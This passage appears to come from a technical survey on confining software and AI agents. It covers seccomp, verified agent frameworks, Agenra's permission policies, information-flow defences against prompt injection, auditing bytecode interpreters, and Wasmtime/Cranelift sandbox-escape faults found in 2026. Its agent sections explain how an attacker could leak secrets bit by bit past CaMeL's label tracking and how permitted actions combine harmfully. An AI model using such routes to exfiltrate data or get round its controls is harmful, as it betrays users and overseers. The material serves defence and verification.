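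Johnson and colleagues report that Chrome and OpenSSH use seccomp. The evidence that coding agents use it is indirect. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, list Bubblewrap, Docker and Podman among the sandboxes that confine agents using mechanisms such as seccomp filters. Zhou and colleagues describe Claude Code as using an operating-system sandbox such as Bubblewrap. Even so, Claude Code may not filter system calls, because Bubblewrap installs a filter only if the program that starts it supplies one.

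### Containment verification

An agent framework is the software that turns a language model's output into actions. It usually gives the model a fixed list of action types, such as "read a file" with a path as its argument. Moon and Varshney propose proving that the framework enforces a policy on these actions whatever the model outputs. The proof treats the model as a procedure that may return any action at any time, much like the worst-case guest in a virtual machine's threat model.

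The policy is a condition on each step. It can refer to the state before the step, the action, the effect on the outside world and the state afterwards. An action that the framework rejects counts as a step with no effect. The theorem connects an abstract specification to a more detailed model of the framework:

```
if    every step of the specification obeys the policy, for any actions
and   the two start in matching states
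and   every step of the framework matches a step of the specification
      with the same action, and the policy carries over between them
then  every step of the framework obeys the policy, for any actions
```

The proof is a short induction. Each run of the framework has a matching run of the specification, which obeys the policy at every step.

Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a minimal framework. The verified version has four action types. Its policy lets the agent read files only in its workspace, call only listed tools and take a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specification, the detailed model and the proof. The verification tool Dafny checked them, then translated the verified code into Python.

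A model given the code might write a specification that only describes what the code already does, so the researchers hid the code from the model during the step that derives the safety property. They also required Dafny to reject the proof after someone gutted its central condition, and again after a language model inserted a plausible mistake.

They ran the whole process four times on two example agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents. Dafny accepted all the final proofs, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens.

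The template for the safety property had no field for what the retrieval agent does, and when the model could see the code, it left the nearest field empty. A rule about every entry in an empty list is always true, so Dafny accepted a specification whose rule for that field constrained nothing. The tests with deliberate mistakes did not catch the problem.

The trusted base includes the policy, the definition of which states and effects match, Dafny and its compiler, and the code that turns the model's text into a typed action. The largest assumption is that the agent can affect the outside world only through these typed actions. This is hard to guarantee in Python, where any code in the process can open a file directly. A bytecode machine with a proof of confinement would be a good fit, because its guest can act only through CALL.

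The guarantee also depends on how narrow the actions are. If one action is "run this shell command", the policy can allow or forbid commands but cannot easily limit what an allowed command does.

### Agenra and permissions that run out

A list of permitted actions does not express a rule such as "send this report to Alice, once". Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, present a policy language for such rules, with a core written and verified in Lean that checks each call before the tool runs. In their main example, an agent has to send the public part of a private report. The policy has three requirements:

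- The body of the message must come from Sanitize, a function that keeps only approved fields.
- The recipient must be the address that a particular directory lookup returned.
- The agent may try to send only once.

The agent refers to values by handles, so Agenra can trace each value to the call that produced it. Agenra deducts the permission before the tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails, because a message may have gone out even though the mail service reported an error.

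Permissions that run out make a policy hard to change safely. Agenra tries permissions in order and charges the first one that fits and has uses left. Suppose an agent may delete A and B once each, and somebody widens the first permission:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Permission 1 | delete B, once | delete A or B, once |
| Permission 2 | delete A, once | delete A, once |
| Agent deletes A, then B | both succeed | B fails, because A used permission 1 |
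| Agent deletes A twice | the second fails | both succeed |

The wider permission blocks a legitimate task and allows a forbidden one. Choosing permissions more cleverly cannot always avoid blocking legitimate tasks. If one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C, the monitor must count a call for A against one of them before it receives the next call, which could be for B or C.

Agenra's main theorem identifies changes that never block an existing task. Let Adm(P) be all the sequences of calls that policy P admits, with the same results from the tools. A change from P to P′ preserves existing tasks if

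```
Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′)
```

The theorem is that this holds for sequences of any length if the change only raises limits, adds permissions at the end, or swaps neighbouring permissions that can't both match the same request. For other changes to policies with finite limits, a Python program proposes how the old and new usage counters correspond. Lean then checks that every charge possible under the old policy has a counterpart under the new one.

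Shivakumar and colleagues tested Agenra on 51 policy changes. It certified all 21 that preserve existing tasks and none of the 30 that don't, and replaying the calls confirmed each lost task. It also certified a real change that raised a limit in an open-source agent application. Because the researchers wrote the 51 changes themselves, the results don't show how often changes made in practice would break existing tasks.

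A change that keeps every old task working passes the check, but it can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending the report from one to two lets the agent send it twice.

A second theorem covers where arguments come from. For example, if a rule requires a message's body to come from Sanitize, then the body of every admitted message did come from Sanitize. That rule does not restrict what goes into Sanitize. In one test, an attacker's text passed through Sanitize and satisfied the rule, until the researchers added another rule about the function's input.

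The trusted base includes Lean's compiler and the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to Lean. Agenra also relies on the tools to have only the effects they declare, the directory to return the right address, and Sanitize to remove what it should. The theorems assume that the agent makes one call at a time.

### When permitted actions are harmful together

The main objection to rules about actions is that individually acceptable calls can form an unacceptable combination, as in the program at the start of this section. The rule with the extra bit was too restrictive because it recorded only that the guest had read the record. Information-flow control instead labels each value, as taint tracking does, so function 2 can reject the secret byte and still send a constant.

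Agenra includes labels of this kind. If an agent combines a public summary with the private report, the result is confidential. A third theorem shows that no admitted outgoing message depends on a confidential source, except through a step that the application trusts to release information. The theorem holds only if the application tracks every dependency and labels its sources correctly.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that labels are easy to get wrong, using the example of CaMeL, a leading defence against prompt injection. In CaMeL, one model plans and writes code without reading untrusted data, and another reads that data but cannot act. CaMeL's tracking misses leaks through a branch the program does not take, the same problem that Wanilla solves for WebAssembly. CaMeL also reruns failed programs in a loop that it does not track.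 Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on one bit of a secret, so an attacker who can influence many reruns could learn the whole secret bit by bit.

Garby and colleagues' alternative is the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Prompting a model is an operation in the language, and any code the model writes runs under the same rules. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model, which becomes untrusted once the program sends it untrusted text. To avoid this, a program can copy the conversation, ask about the text there and discard the copy. The answer keeps its untrusted label, but the main conversation stays trusted.

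A Lean proof establishes noninterference for every program in the calculus. Because a model's answers are random, the theorem is about probabilities. Roughly, changing a secret must not change how likely each public result is, though it may affect whether the program finishes. The interpreter that calls the model is the Lean program that the theorems describe, so there is no separate implementation that could differ from it.

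Useful agents need exceptions, such as acting on a payment request in an email. The calculus has an operation called endorse that marks an untrusted value as trusted. A further theorem shows that using endorse does not weaken the protection of secrets. An auditor can find every exception by searching for endorse, but still has to judge whether each is justified.

Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in the calculus on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its policy checks turned off, and turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Zhou and colleagues, who used an existing Haskell library for information flow, also report completing more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL.

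An agent can combine permitted actions in harmful ways even if it cannot leak secrets. For example, an agent with permission to delete a file and permission to delete the file's backup can delete both without revealing anything. A history rule could forbid the second deletion after the first, but somebody has to anticipate that combination and write the rule before the agent runs.

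## Auditing the code, the specification and the proof

An audit of a small bytecode machine can follow six steps:

1. Fix the claim, the version, the configuration and the attacker.
2. List the trusted base, with the number of lines in each part.
3. Check each instruction against the semantics.
4. Review the validator, the compiler and the host functions.
5. Test the machine.
6. Record which parts nobody examined.

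If the machine comes with a proof, the auditor should review it before the third step, because a good proof makes some of the later reading unnecessary.

### The claim and the trusted base

An auditor needs a more specific claim to check than "The machine is secure." For the example machine, it could be: "In version 1.2, running in the interpreter, no guest can read or write any memory cell except its own 64. The attacker chooses the program and the starting memory but not the host's code."

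Whether a claim about hostile guests holds can depend on the configuration. Wasmi, a WebAssembly interpreter, has a setting that skips function validation, according to Runtime Verification's *Security Audit Report* (2024). Its execution code omits checks that validation normally makes unnecessary, so such a claim is only worth auditing with validation turned on.

Line counts show which parts an auditor can read in full. In WaVe, the verified system interface from the previous section, an auditor could start with the 43-line policy, since a mistake there could make the proof worthless. Nobody can read all of Linux or the Rust compiler for one audit, so the auditor records the version and the reason for trusting it.

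### Nine instructions and six questions

For the example machine, the auditor can ask six questions about each of the nine instructions, which gives a grid of 54 entries. These are the rows for LOAD and JZ:

| | Stack underflow | Stack overflow | Address bounds | Wrapping | Next program counter | Fuel charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOAD | traps if the stack is empty | impossible, since it removes one value and adds one | traps if the address is above 63 | no arithmetic, but the address must already be a byte | pc + 1 | 1 |
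| JZ t | traps if the stack is empty | impossible, since it only removes a value | uses no address | no arithmetic, but the value must already be a byte | t if the value is 0, otherwise pc + 1 | 1, whether or not it jumps |

These entries come from the semantics. Next to each, the auditor notes the lines of code that implement it and a test that would fail if that code were wrong. The grid should also include entries such as "uses no address", because a blank could mean that nobody checked.

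| Test | Correct result | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| PUSH 64, LOAD | trap | the bounds check allows 64 |
| PUSH 0 eight times, then LOAD | success, with eight values on the stack | the code adds the new value before removing the address, and finds the stack full |
| PUSH 200, PUSH 56, ADD, JZ 5 | jump, because 256 wraps to 0 | ADD leaves 256 in a wider register |
| PUSH 0, JZ 0, with 10 units of fuel | stop after 10 steps | jumps use no fuel |

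The grid treats each instruction separately, so it can miss faults that arise only when several instructions combine, such as a compiler removing a bounds check because of an earlier instruction. It also grows quickly, and the 171 instruction codes in the WebAssembly draft that Watt mechanised would require 1,026 entries.

### What one component assumes about another

Fast interpreters skip checks that an earlier stage should have made unnecessary. The auditor must write down the assumption behind each skipped check and find the code that guarantees it.

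Wasmi translates WebAssembly's stack code into its own register instructions before running them. The part that runs them uses a lot of "unsafe" Rust. Runtime Verification listed what this code takes for granted, including the following:

- Every jump stays inside its function.
- Every register number is within the range set aside for the current call.
- A jump table comes directly before the jump or return instructions it selects from.

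If the translator breaks one of these rules, the interpreter may run bytes that aren't instructions or access the wrong memory. The auditors recommended checking the translated code in a separate pass before running it. Wasmi's developers planned such checks, but only for debug builds because of the overhead.

Shortcuts in a compiler or translator deserve particular attention. WebAssembly's "select" instruction chooses one of two values. When Wasmi's translator can tell in advance which it will be, it can reuse the register that already holds that value. A later instruction might overwrite the register, so the translator copies the value first. The auditors link this precaution to a wrong result found by random testing. They also noticed that a similar shortcut, used when both values are in the same register, makes no copy. They could not tell whether this was safe, so they asked the developers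 to document why it was or add the copy.

For host functions, the auditor follows each value from the guest to the system call. This would have exposed a fault in Wasmer in which a host function checked one version of a path and passed another to the operating system.

### Reviewing a proof

A proof assistant has already checked every step of the proof, so the auditor can concentrate on what the theorem states. Suppose the example machine came with this theorem:

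```
if    the program can reach state σ from a starting state
and   every address the program uses is at most 63
then  T(σ) ⊆ {0, …, 63}
```

The second condition assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove, so the theorem would be true even of a machine with no bounds check. An auditor can test a suspicious condition by deleting it and rerunning the proof. If the proof still works, the condition was unnecessary. If the proof fails and somebody finds a counterexample, such as `PUSH 200, LOAD` on a machine without the check, the guarantee depended on the condition.

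*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates this for Lean. In one example, a function moves a number x into the range from lo to hi. A theorem states that the result is never above hi, provided that lo ≤ hi. If the condition is removed, the tool finds a counterexample at lo = 1, hi = 0 and x = 1, so the condition is needed. A second theorem states, under the same condition, that the result is never below lo. Its proof works without the condition, so the reviewer rejects the statement as narrower than intended. On 1,527 human-labelled statements, 88% to 96% of those the tool flagged as unfaithful were unfaithful. These percentages do not account for unfaithful statements the tool missed.

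The auditor must also read every definition that the theorem uses. If T recorded only the addresses that STORE uses, the theorem would hold even if a guest could read any address.

A Lean proof can depend on unproved assumptions, because Lean lets people leave a gap in a proof with the word "sorry" and add axioms, which it accepts without proof. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem relies on, including the one that "sorry" introduces. By default, Che and colleagues' tool allows only Lean's three standard axioms.

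This list does not include assumptions written as conditions of the theorem, so the circular condition above would pass. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which researchers turned an unproved premise into an explicit condition and relied on other checks and mathematical review to catch such assumptions. A later change relaxed the project's list of permitted axioms and let an unfinished proof through, which an audit noticed 14 minutes later. An outside auditor should therefore generate the list of axioms independently rather than trust the project's automatic check.

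If a theorem's conditions contradict each other, the theorem is true whatever its conclusion, so proving it is useless. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a case involving the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. A translation of the formal statement back into ordinary language had passed as faithful, but a review of the proof found that two of the statement's conditions contradicted each other. The researchers now replace the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and run the proof again. If it still succeeds, the conditions are probably contradictory.

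This test can miss a contradiction that the original proof doesn't use. For the example machine, it is easy to show that the conditions are consistent by giving a case that meets them all, such as PUSH 5, HALT with 10 units of fuel. The auditor should also try a hostile program, because consistent conditions can still exclude every guest that matters. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) lists similar ways a proof about a storage system can be empty. For example, if a guard refuses every write, a theorem about permitted writes covers nothing.

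The proof may be about an older version of the program than the one shipped, or about source code that somebody changed before building the release. To check, the auditor can rebuild the program and compare the result with the released file byte by byte. This works only if the build is reproducible, which means that the same source and tools always produce the same bytes. *KAPPA* (2026), a system that uses Lean to check proofs in statistics papers, includes a private rebuild among its twelve mechanical checks. It also reports which conditions the proof uses and who last changed the audited files.

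People easily confuse whether a proof is complete with whether its statement is faithful to the original claim. *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, judges the two separately and notes that an agent can produce a valid proof about the wrong data layout.

### Breaking the code on purpose

Another way to examine a specification is to introduce errors into the code and see whether the proof fails. This is a form of mutation testing, which was originally a way to evaluate tests. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. If a mutant passes them all, the tests may have a gap.

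With a proof in place of the tests, three mutants of the example machine would give these results:

| Change | Proof of confinement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LOAD accepts a ≤ 64 instead of a ≤ 63 | fails | address 64 is outside the memory |
| ADD wraps at 128 instead of 256 | succeeds | confinement does not require correct sums |
| LOAD tests a < 64 instead of a ≤ 63 | succeeds | the two tests mean the same for whole numbers |

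If the first mutant passed, something would be seriously wrong with the theorem or its connection to the code. The second shows a gap in what the theorem covers, and the auditor should compare that gap with the original claim. The third is harmless. A proof can fail on a harmless change just because its steps depend on the old code, so the auditor has to check why it failed.

This kind of test has exposed weaknesses in real verified systems. IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny, had code to ensure that it carried out each request only once. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers removed this protection with a small patch, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require it.

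In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 Dafny programs. One program was meant to return the elements common to two lists. Its specification required every returned element to be in both lists but did not require the program to return all such elements, so a changed version, or mutant, that always returned an empty list passed. The researchers examined 284 surviving mutants by hand and identified five weak specifications, so this method can require a lot of reading for each weakness it finds.

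Silva and colleagues reduce that work by running the original and the mutant on the same inputs. They report a specification as weak only if both programs pass verification against it and give different outputs for some permitted input. One program calculated how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative. For a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462, but a mutant that always returns 0 also satisfies the specification. In one group of programs from a public benchmark, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak in this sense.

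Confinement is also weak in this sense, because it allows any answer as long as the guest stays in its memory. This isn't a defect if the host needs only confinement. The auditor has to judge whether the alternative behaviour would violate the claim, because a tool can't determine that from the specification alone.

A reviewer can also test a specification by deliberately writing a wrong program. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix software problems with proofs, one reviewing agent tries to write an implementation that satisfies the specification but breaks the intended behaviour. Another looks for cases where the specification and the original request disagree. The first agent found no such implementation for 2,997 specifications, found one for each of two others, and was inconclusive on two more. The release excludes those four.

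### Fuzzing and differential testing

Fuzzing means running a program on many random inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new code and changes them slightly to make more inputs. On the example machine, it might start with PUSH 3, HALT. If a random change produces PUSH 3, LOAD, HALT, that input reaches the code for LOAD for the first time, so the fuzzer keeps it for further changes.

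Some code runs only for particular values that random changes rarely produce, such as the largest possible number. The fuzzer honggfuzz therefore also measures how close the two values in a comparison are and prioritizes inputs that bring them closer.

A fuzzer can reach high coverage and still miss faults. The program PUSH 3, LOAD, HALT runs the bounds check in LOAD, but it gives the same result whether the limit is 63 or mistakenly 64. *Weaver* (2026) describes a fuzzer for the boundary between JavaScript and WebAssembly in browser engines. It reached more code than its competitors on all four measures, but none of the fuzzers found a new bug in three days.

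A fuzzer also needs a way to recognise a fault. Crashes are obvious, and special builds can detect many memory errors, but a wrong result gives no such signal. Differential testing can find wrong results by running the same program on two implementations and comparing the outputs. The Wasmtime team, for example, compares Wasmtime with a verified interpreter. This method misses mistakes that both implementations share, and it can raise false alarms where the standard allows results to differ, such as when one engine runs out of stack space before the other.

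Neither method provides much evidence about programs that no generator produces. If the generated programs never call a particular host function, for example, millions of runs leave that function untested.

### Eight weeks on Wasmi

The blockchain network Stellar commissioned Runtime Verification to audit version 0.36.0 of Wasmi between August and October 2024. The auditors considered a complete analysis impossible in eight weeks, so they prioritized recent code, then code with a lot of unsafe Rust, then complicated code. They examined the part that runs instructions before the part that translates them, and published a result for each of the translator's 17 main files, six of which had no issues.

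Meanwhile, two computers with 32 processor threads each ran fuzzers for about 13 machine-weeks in total:

| What the fuzzers tested | Machine-days | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 14 | 1 |
| Execution | 34 | 4 |
| Agreement with Wasmtime and an older version of Wasmi | 30 | 3 |
| Running time per unit of fuel | 13 | 0 |

Three of the eight faults silently produced wrong results, two caused memory errors, two caused crashes or failed internal checks, and one made the interpreter hang. Only the comparison with other implementations found the wrong results.

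The auditors improved the existing fuzzers. One had called every function with the number 1 for each argument, so they switched it to random arguments, which reached more of the code in fewer runs. They also had the generator enable a different subset of WebAssembly's features in each program, because enabling every feature at once left too little room in a single program to test any of them thoroughly.

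The auditors searched for programs that run too long for their fuel and found none, but they later discovered bugs in one of the fuzzers they had written for the search. They warned against treating the lack of findings as evidence of safety. Reading the code revealed a fault in how Wasmi charged fuel. It charged one unit for every 64 bytes in a memory operation and rounded down, so the charge for 63 bytes was zero. A guest could copy 63,000 bytes in 1,000 pieces with no charge for the bytes, while a single copy of the same size would have used 984 units. The auditors recommended rounding up.

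The auditor's summary page, Runtime Verification's *Wasmi* (2024), lists three high-severity findings and nine of lower severity. One high-severity fault caused writes outside reserved memory. It could occur only with a WebAssembly feature that Stellar had turned off, but the auditors rated it high because the underlying design might cause similar errors elsewhere. Wasmi's developers had fixed all the crashes and wrong results by the time the report came out, but the fuel fault and a high-severity problem with calculations on memory addresses were still open. The auditors also noted that one person did most of Wasmi's maintenance.

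An audit covers only the versions that the auditors examined. Wasmi's documentation lists this audit for versions 0.36.0 to 0.38.0 and an earlier one by SRLabs for 0.31.0. In December 2025, developers disclosed a fault in several later versions, starting with 0.41.0. The faulty code was written after both audits. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-66627 Detail*, a guest could enlarge its memory in a certain way and cause Wasmi to use memory that it had already released. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66627* (2025) lists version 1.0.1 among the fixes.

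Mulligan, a board member of the eBPF Foundation, describes an independent expert review of eBPF's most critical execution paths. Developers are also adding kernel tools that detect memory errors in JIT-compiled programs.

### Records for checking a past run

An audit says what a machine should do, but a customer or investigator may need to know what one particular guest did last month. If the machine is deterministic apart from its host functions, a third party can repeat the run from these records:

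- the program
- the exact version of the machine and its configuration, including the fuel and the permitted host functions
- the starting memory
- every call to a host function, with its argument and answer
- the final state and, optionally, a trace of every instruction

The third party runs the program again but supplies the recorded answers instead of calling the host functions. For the program in the previous section that sent out a private byte, the record of calls would be:

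```
CALL 1    argument 0    answer 7
CALL 2    argument 7    answer 0
```

If the guest sends anything other than 7 during the replay, either the record is wrong or the machine did not follow its semantics. A trace helps find the first step that differs.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data is altered. Bochkov's calculating machine for language models computes one hash for the program and another for the result, which covers the final state, the output, the trace and the program's hash. The result hash doesn't cover the configuration, however, and the supplied replay command uses the default settings. If a run took 1,500 steps under a raised limit, the replay would stop at 1,024 and give a different hash, even without tampering. The trace also needs careful reading, because it can include output that the machine rejected for exceeding the output limit.

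A matching replay shows that the guest would have made these requests if it had received these answers, but not that the answers were genuine. The host could have recorded 7 when the database returned 9. A host that keeps both the record and its hash can also change the record and recompute the hash, so it should give the hash to somebody else soon after the run.

The records may contain secrets, like the 7 above. Publishing only a hash of that byte would not hide it, because anyone could hash all 256 possible values and compare the results. The host can prevent this by hashing the byte together with a long random number and revealing that number only to the person who checks the run.

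## Keeping the proof in step with changing code

A proof, like an audit, covers one version of the code, and Wasmtime's record in 2026 shows the risk of changing the code afterwards. Researchers had formally verified part of its compiler, Cranelift, but the model they used fell behind the releases. One of the faults that followed was of a kind that the verification could detect.

### How researchers verified Cranelift's lowering rules

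Cranelift turns WebAssembly into intermediate code, optimises it, selects machine instructions, assigns registers and writes out the result. In *Full-Stack Correctness in Wasm*, Fallin (2025), who works on Cranelift, counts about one serious compiler fault every two years, despite heavy testing by its developers. The team is too small to prove all of the roughly 200,000 lines of existing code correct, so the researchers began with instruction selection, where bugs are more common.

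This stage uses lowering rules written in a small language called ISLE. The left side of a rule is a pattern in the intermediate code, and the right side gives the machine instructions that replace it. For example, one rule replaces a 64-bit rotation with ARM64's rotate instruction. A tool named Crocus, according to Bytecode Alliance's *Crocus*, translates rules into formulas about bits and searches all possible inputs for a counterexample. For each rule, it asks an SMT solver this question:

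```
Is there an input that matches the left side
and for which the two sides give different results?
```

As with Agni, the solver proves the rule correct if no counterexample exists. Many rules apply to numbers of several widths, so the tool checks each width separately.

A fault from 2023 shows what the solver can find. The intermediate code multiplied a 32-bit index by 8 and then extended the result to 64 bits. A rule for x86-64 swapped the two operations:

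```
left side     base + extend((index × 8) mod 2³²)
right side    base + (extend(index) × 8)
```

The two sides agree for small indexes, but for an index of 2²⁹ the left side wraps to the start of the guest's memory, while the right side gives an address 4 GiB further on. Larger indexes let a guest reach more than 30 GiB beyond its memory. Crocus found this fault again when run on the old rule, and it also found errors in rare cases of division and other operations.

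The rules also use small functions written in Rust, which Crocus cannot analyse. Each one needs a handwritten specification, and a mistake in that specification can make a wrong rule pass. McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues reduced this work with a newer tool, Arrival, which can follow a chain of rules and derives the meaning of machine instructions from authoritative descriptions of the processor. It needs 2.6 times fewer handwritten specifications than earlier methods and covers nearly all the ARM64 rules that core WebAssembly programs can reach.

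The 2021 fault that let guests escape from Wasmtime and Lucet arose between two compiler stages, so verified rules would not have prevented it. On x86-64, a 32-bit addition also clears the upper half of its 64-bit register, so Cranelift left out the separate instruction to clear it. When registers ran short, the register allocator saved only the lower 32 bits, then filled the upper half with copies of the highest saved bit when it reloaded them. An address of 3 GiB came back as −1 GiB, which is outside the guest's memory.

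### Three weeks of searching with language models

In *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), the Bytecode Alliance, the organisation behind Wasmtime, describes a new kind of search for security faults. Developers from Mozilla, Akamai, F5 and the University of California San Diego had language-model agents examine the two compilers and the runtime code that uses unsafe Rust. The agents then tried to reproduce each suspected fault with a working test, which helps weed out false alarms.

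The search lasted three weeks and produced 11 of the 12 advisories that Wasmtime published on 9 April. Two of the 11 were critical. A user found the twelfth issue in ordinary use. The release contained three times as many advisories as the project published in all of 2025. The search found less after the first week and no new security issues after the second.

| Component | Findings | Kinds of fault |
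|---|---|---|
| Winch | 4, one critical | access to host memory, a leak of host data, a host crash, a wrongly sized return value |
| Cranelift | 2, one critical | a wrong address on ARM64, an oversized read on x86-64 |
| Text passed between WebAssembly components | 3 | an out-of-bounds read, an out-of-bounds write, a host crash |
| Other runtime code | 2 | a host crash, data left over from another guest |

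Wasmtime's other compiler, Winch, compiles programs faster than Cranelift but produces slower code, as Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime 35 Brings AArch64 Support in Winch* explains. Cranelift is the default, so the critical fault in Winch affected only hosts that had chosen Winch. Neither critical fault affected Cranelift on x86-64, historically the most common choice in production.

Gaps in the existing tests explain some of the findings. Wasmtime's fuzzers checked that valid text passed correctly between components, but didn't test invalid text. The developers think a fuzzer that tested invalid text could have found all three faults in the third row. They also had no continuous fuzzing on ARM64, because the Google service they use doesn't offer ARM64 machines. They don't know whether continuous fuzzing would have found the ARM64 faults.

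According to JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1359* (2026), one of the Winch faults arose when developers refactored how compiled code refers to tables but didn't update the corresponding code in Winch. A guest could then modify the wrong table or crash the host by using one that didn't exist.

### A shift amount with the wrong mask

Cranelift's critical fault was in a lowering rule for ARM64. The rule combines a shift, an addition and a load into one machine instruction, and it should apply only when the shift amount has a particular value. According to the project's advisory, which JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* reproduces, Cranelift applied the wrong mask to the amount before testing it, so the rule also matched other amounts.

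The effect is easier to see with small numbers. Suppose the example machine had a shift instruction, and the processor had a load instruction that shifts its index by 1. In 8-bit arithmetic, only the lowest three bits of a shift amount count, so the compiler should compare all three with 1. If it compares only the lowest two, this can happen:

```
shift amount       5, which is 101 in binary
lowest two bits    01, so the rule for "shift by 1" matches
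address checked    73 shifted by 5 = 2336, which wraps to 32    passes
address loaded     73 shifted by 1 = 146                        outside the 64 cells
```

The guest passes the bounds check because the compiler calculates the address once for the check and again for the load, and only the second calculation uses the faulty rule. In Wasmtime, this let guests read and write arbitrary host memory.

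A solver finds such a mistake easily. For the small version, the question is:

```
Are there an amount and an x such that
    amount AND 3 = 1   and   (x shifted by amount) ≠ (x shifted by 1)?
```

One answer is a shift amount of 5 with x = 1, for which the two results are 32 and 2. With the correct mask of 7 instead of 3, there is no answer.

The faulty rule entered Cranelift in version 32.0.0, about a year before the search. The researchers' formal model still described the older rules, so the solver had not checked the faulty one. Once the formal model included the changes, verification flagged the same fault that the language models had found. The fault had been in released versions for about six months when the paper on Arrival appeared in October 2025.

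In its list of Wasmtime's security practices, the Bytecode Alliance's post also says that the "Cranelift code generator has been formally verified". The verification covered many lowering rules in an older release, but a reader could easily think it covered the whole code generator in the current one.

Most users were safe because the fault affected only 64-bit WebAssembly memories on ARM64, and only if the host had turned off certain protections. Wasmtime's Spectre defence, which is on by default, prevents Cranelift from generating the kind of load that triggers the fault.

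### Giving each register width its own type

In another fault, disclosed in January 2026, the rule looked correct. The instruction f64.copysign combines the magnitude of one 64-bit number with the sign of another. On x86-64, Cranelift implemented it with instructions that work on 128 bits. This is harmless when the number is in a register, because Cranelift ignores the upper half. But to save instructions, Cranelift can also make an instruction read its operand directly from memory, and here that turned an 8-byte read into a 16-byte read. The longer read could extend past the end of the guest's memory and crash the host.

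cfallin (2026), in *Cranelift*, gives a simplified version of the rule:

```
copysign(a, b)   →   op(op(a), op(b))
```

Nothing in it refers to memory or the width of op. A reviewer would need to know that a and b are 64 bits wide, that op works on 128 bits, and that an automatic conversion elsewhere may turn a into a memory access. A verifier needs the same information. In the discussion, avanhatt, one of the verification researchers, pointed out that the left side appears not to access memory.

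The developers considered several remedies. Removing the automatic conversions would have made every memory access explicit, but an experiment produced 255 type errors that would have needed fixing by hand. They also considered marking the operands that a rule may read from memory, which would make the rules easier to verify but would still rely on rule writers to get the widths right. The developers could also give registers and memory operands of different widths different types.

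They chose separate types and added them by early May. cfallin explains that a 64-bit value can now become a memory operand only if the instruction reads 64 bits. ISLE's type checker catches most mismatches when developers build Cranelift, and the remaining conversions stop with an error. The change exposed three more rules that read the wrong number of bytes, none of which a WebAssembly program could reach. In the smaller of April's two Cranelift faults, described in JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1357* (2026), an instruction also read the wrong number of bytes, loading 16 instead of 8.

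These types prevent only one kind of mistake, but they can't fall behind the code as the formal model did. They are part of the rules, so Cranelift doesn't build if a new rule violates them.

### The later advisories of 2026

Smaller security releases followed in the spring, including one in May for the fault that let guests with read-only access truncate files. On 19 October, the project published two critical advisories about Cranelift, each with a severity of 9.9 out of 10. According to The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026), the maintainers had not reported any attacks. The risk was highest for services that compile other people's programs.

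One of these faults (advisory GHSA-mghf-wjfp-p5xm) affected only ARM64. WebAssembly's br_table instruction jumps to one of a list of places. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115893* (2026), if the list had more than about 256,000 entries, Cranelift gave a conditional branch the wrong target, and a guest could use this to escape. The branch probably could not reach past the table, because a conditional branch on ARM64 can reach about 1 MiB in either direction, and 262,144 entries of 4 bytes each take up exactly 1 MiB.

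Checking the lowering rules would probably not find this, because a rule gives a jump's target as a label, and the distance is known only after Cranelift has laid out the whole function. A checker that reads the finished machine code, like LFI's, can measure the real distance and could reject the jump. Fallin's talk describes ongoing work on such a checker for Cranelift, but it is meant to verify memory accesses.

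The other fault (advisory GHSA-897f-g5gm-fmxm) affected every type of processor. Cranelift numbers the values in a function and packs these numbers into a limited number of bits. In a very large or specially written function, a number could overflow without warning, as OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026) describes, and Cranelift would then use the wrong value. The rule that received this value might be correct, so verifying the rule would not catch the fault.

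On 4 December, another critical advisory reported that various jump offsets in Cranelift could overflow at the ends of their ranges. OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026) gives the severity as 9.8 and lists fixes for four release lines. The overflow resembles the branch-table fault, and the same limit on rule-level checks probably applies.

The runtime had new faults too. vuln.today's *Wasmtime* lists one from early October that could corrupt the machine's state if the host changed that state while a guest was paused partway through a bulk copy. The fault first appeared in version 46, soon after the developers changed table copying so that it could stop when the fuel ran out, and it may have been a side effect of that change.

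| Fault in 2026 | Location | Could a check of the lowering rules find it? |
|---|---|---|
| January and April: 16 bytes read in place of 8 | a rule and an automatic conversion | only if the model includes the width of the read |
| April: wrong mask on ARM64 | a lowering rule | yes, and it did once the model was up to date |
| April: four faults in Winch | a separate compiler | no |
| April: five faults in text handling and other runtime code | the runtime | no |
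| October: branch table | the distance of a jump | probably not |
| October: value number | Cranelift's internal records | no |
| October: paused bulk copy | the runtime | no |
| December: jump offsets | the distance of a jump | probably not |

vuln.today dates the branch-table fault to 2020, so it was already in Cranelift, one of the main targets of April's search, when the agents stopped finding new issues.

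### Whether the checks run on every change

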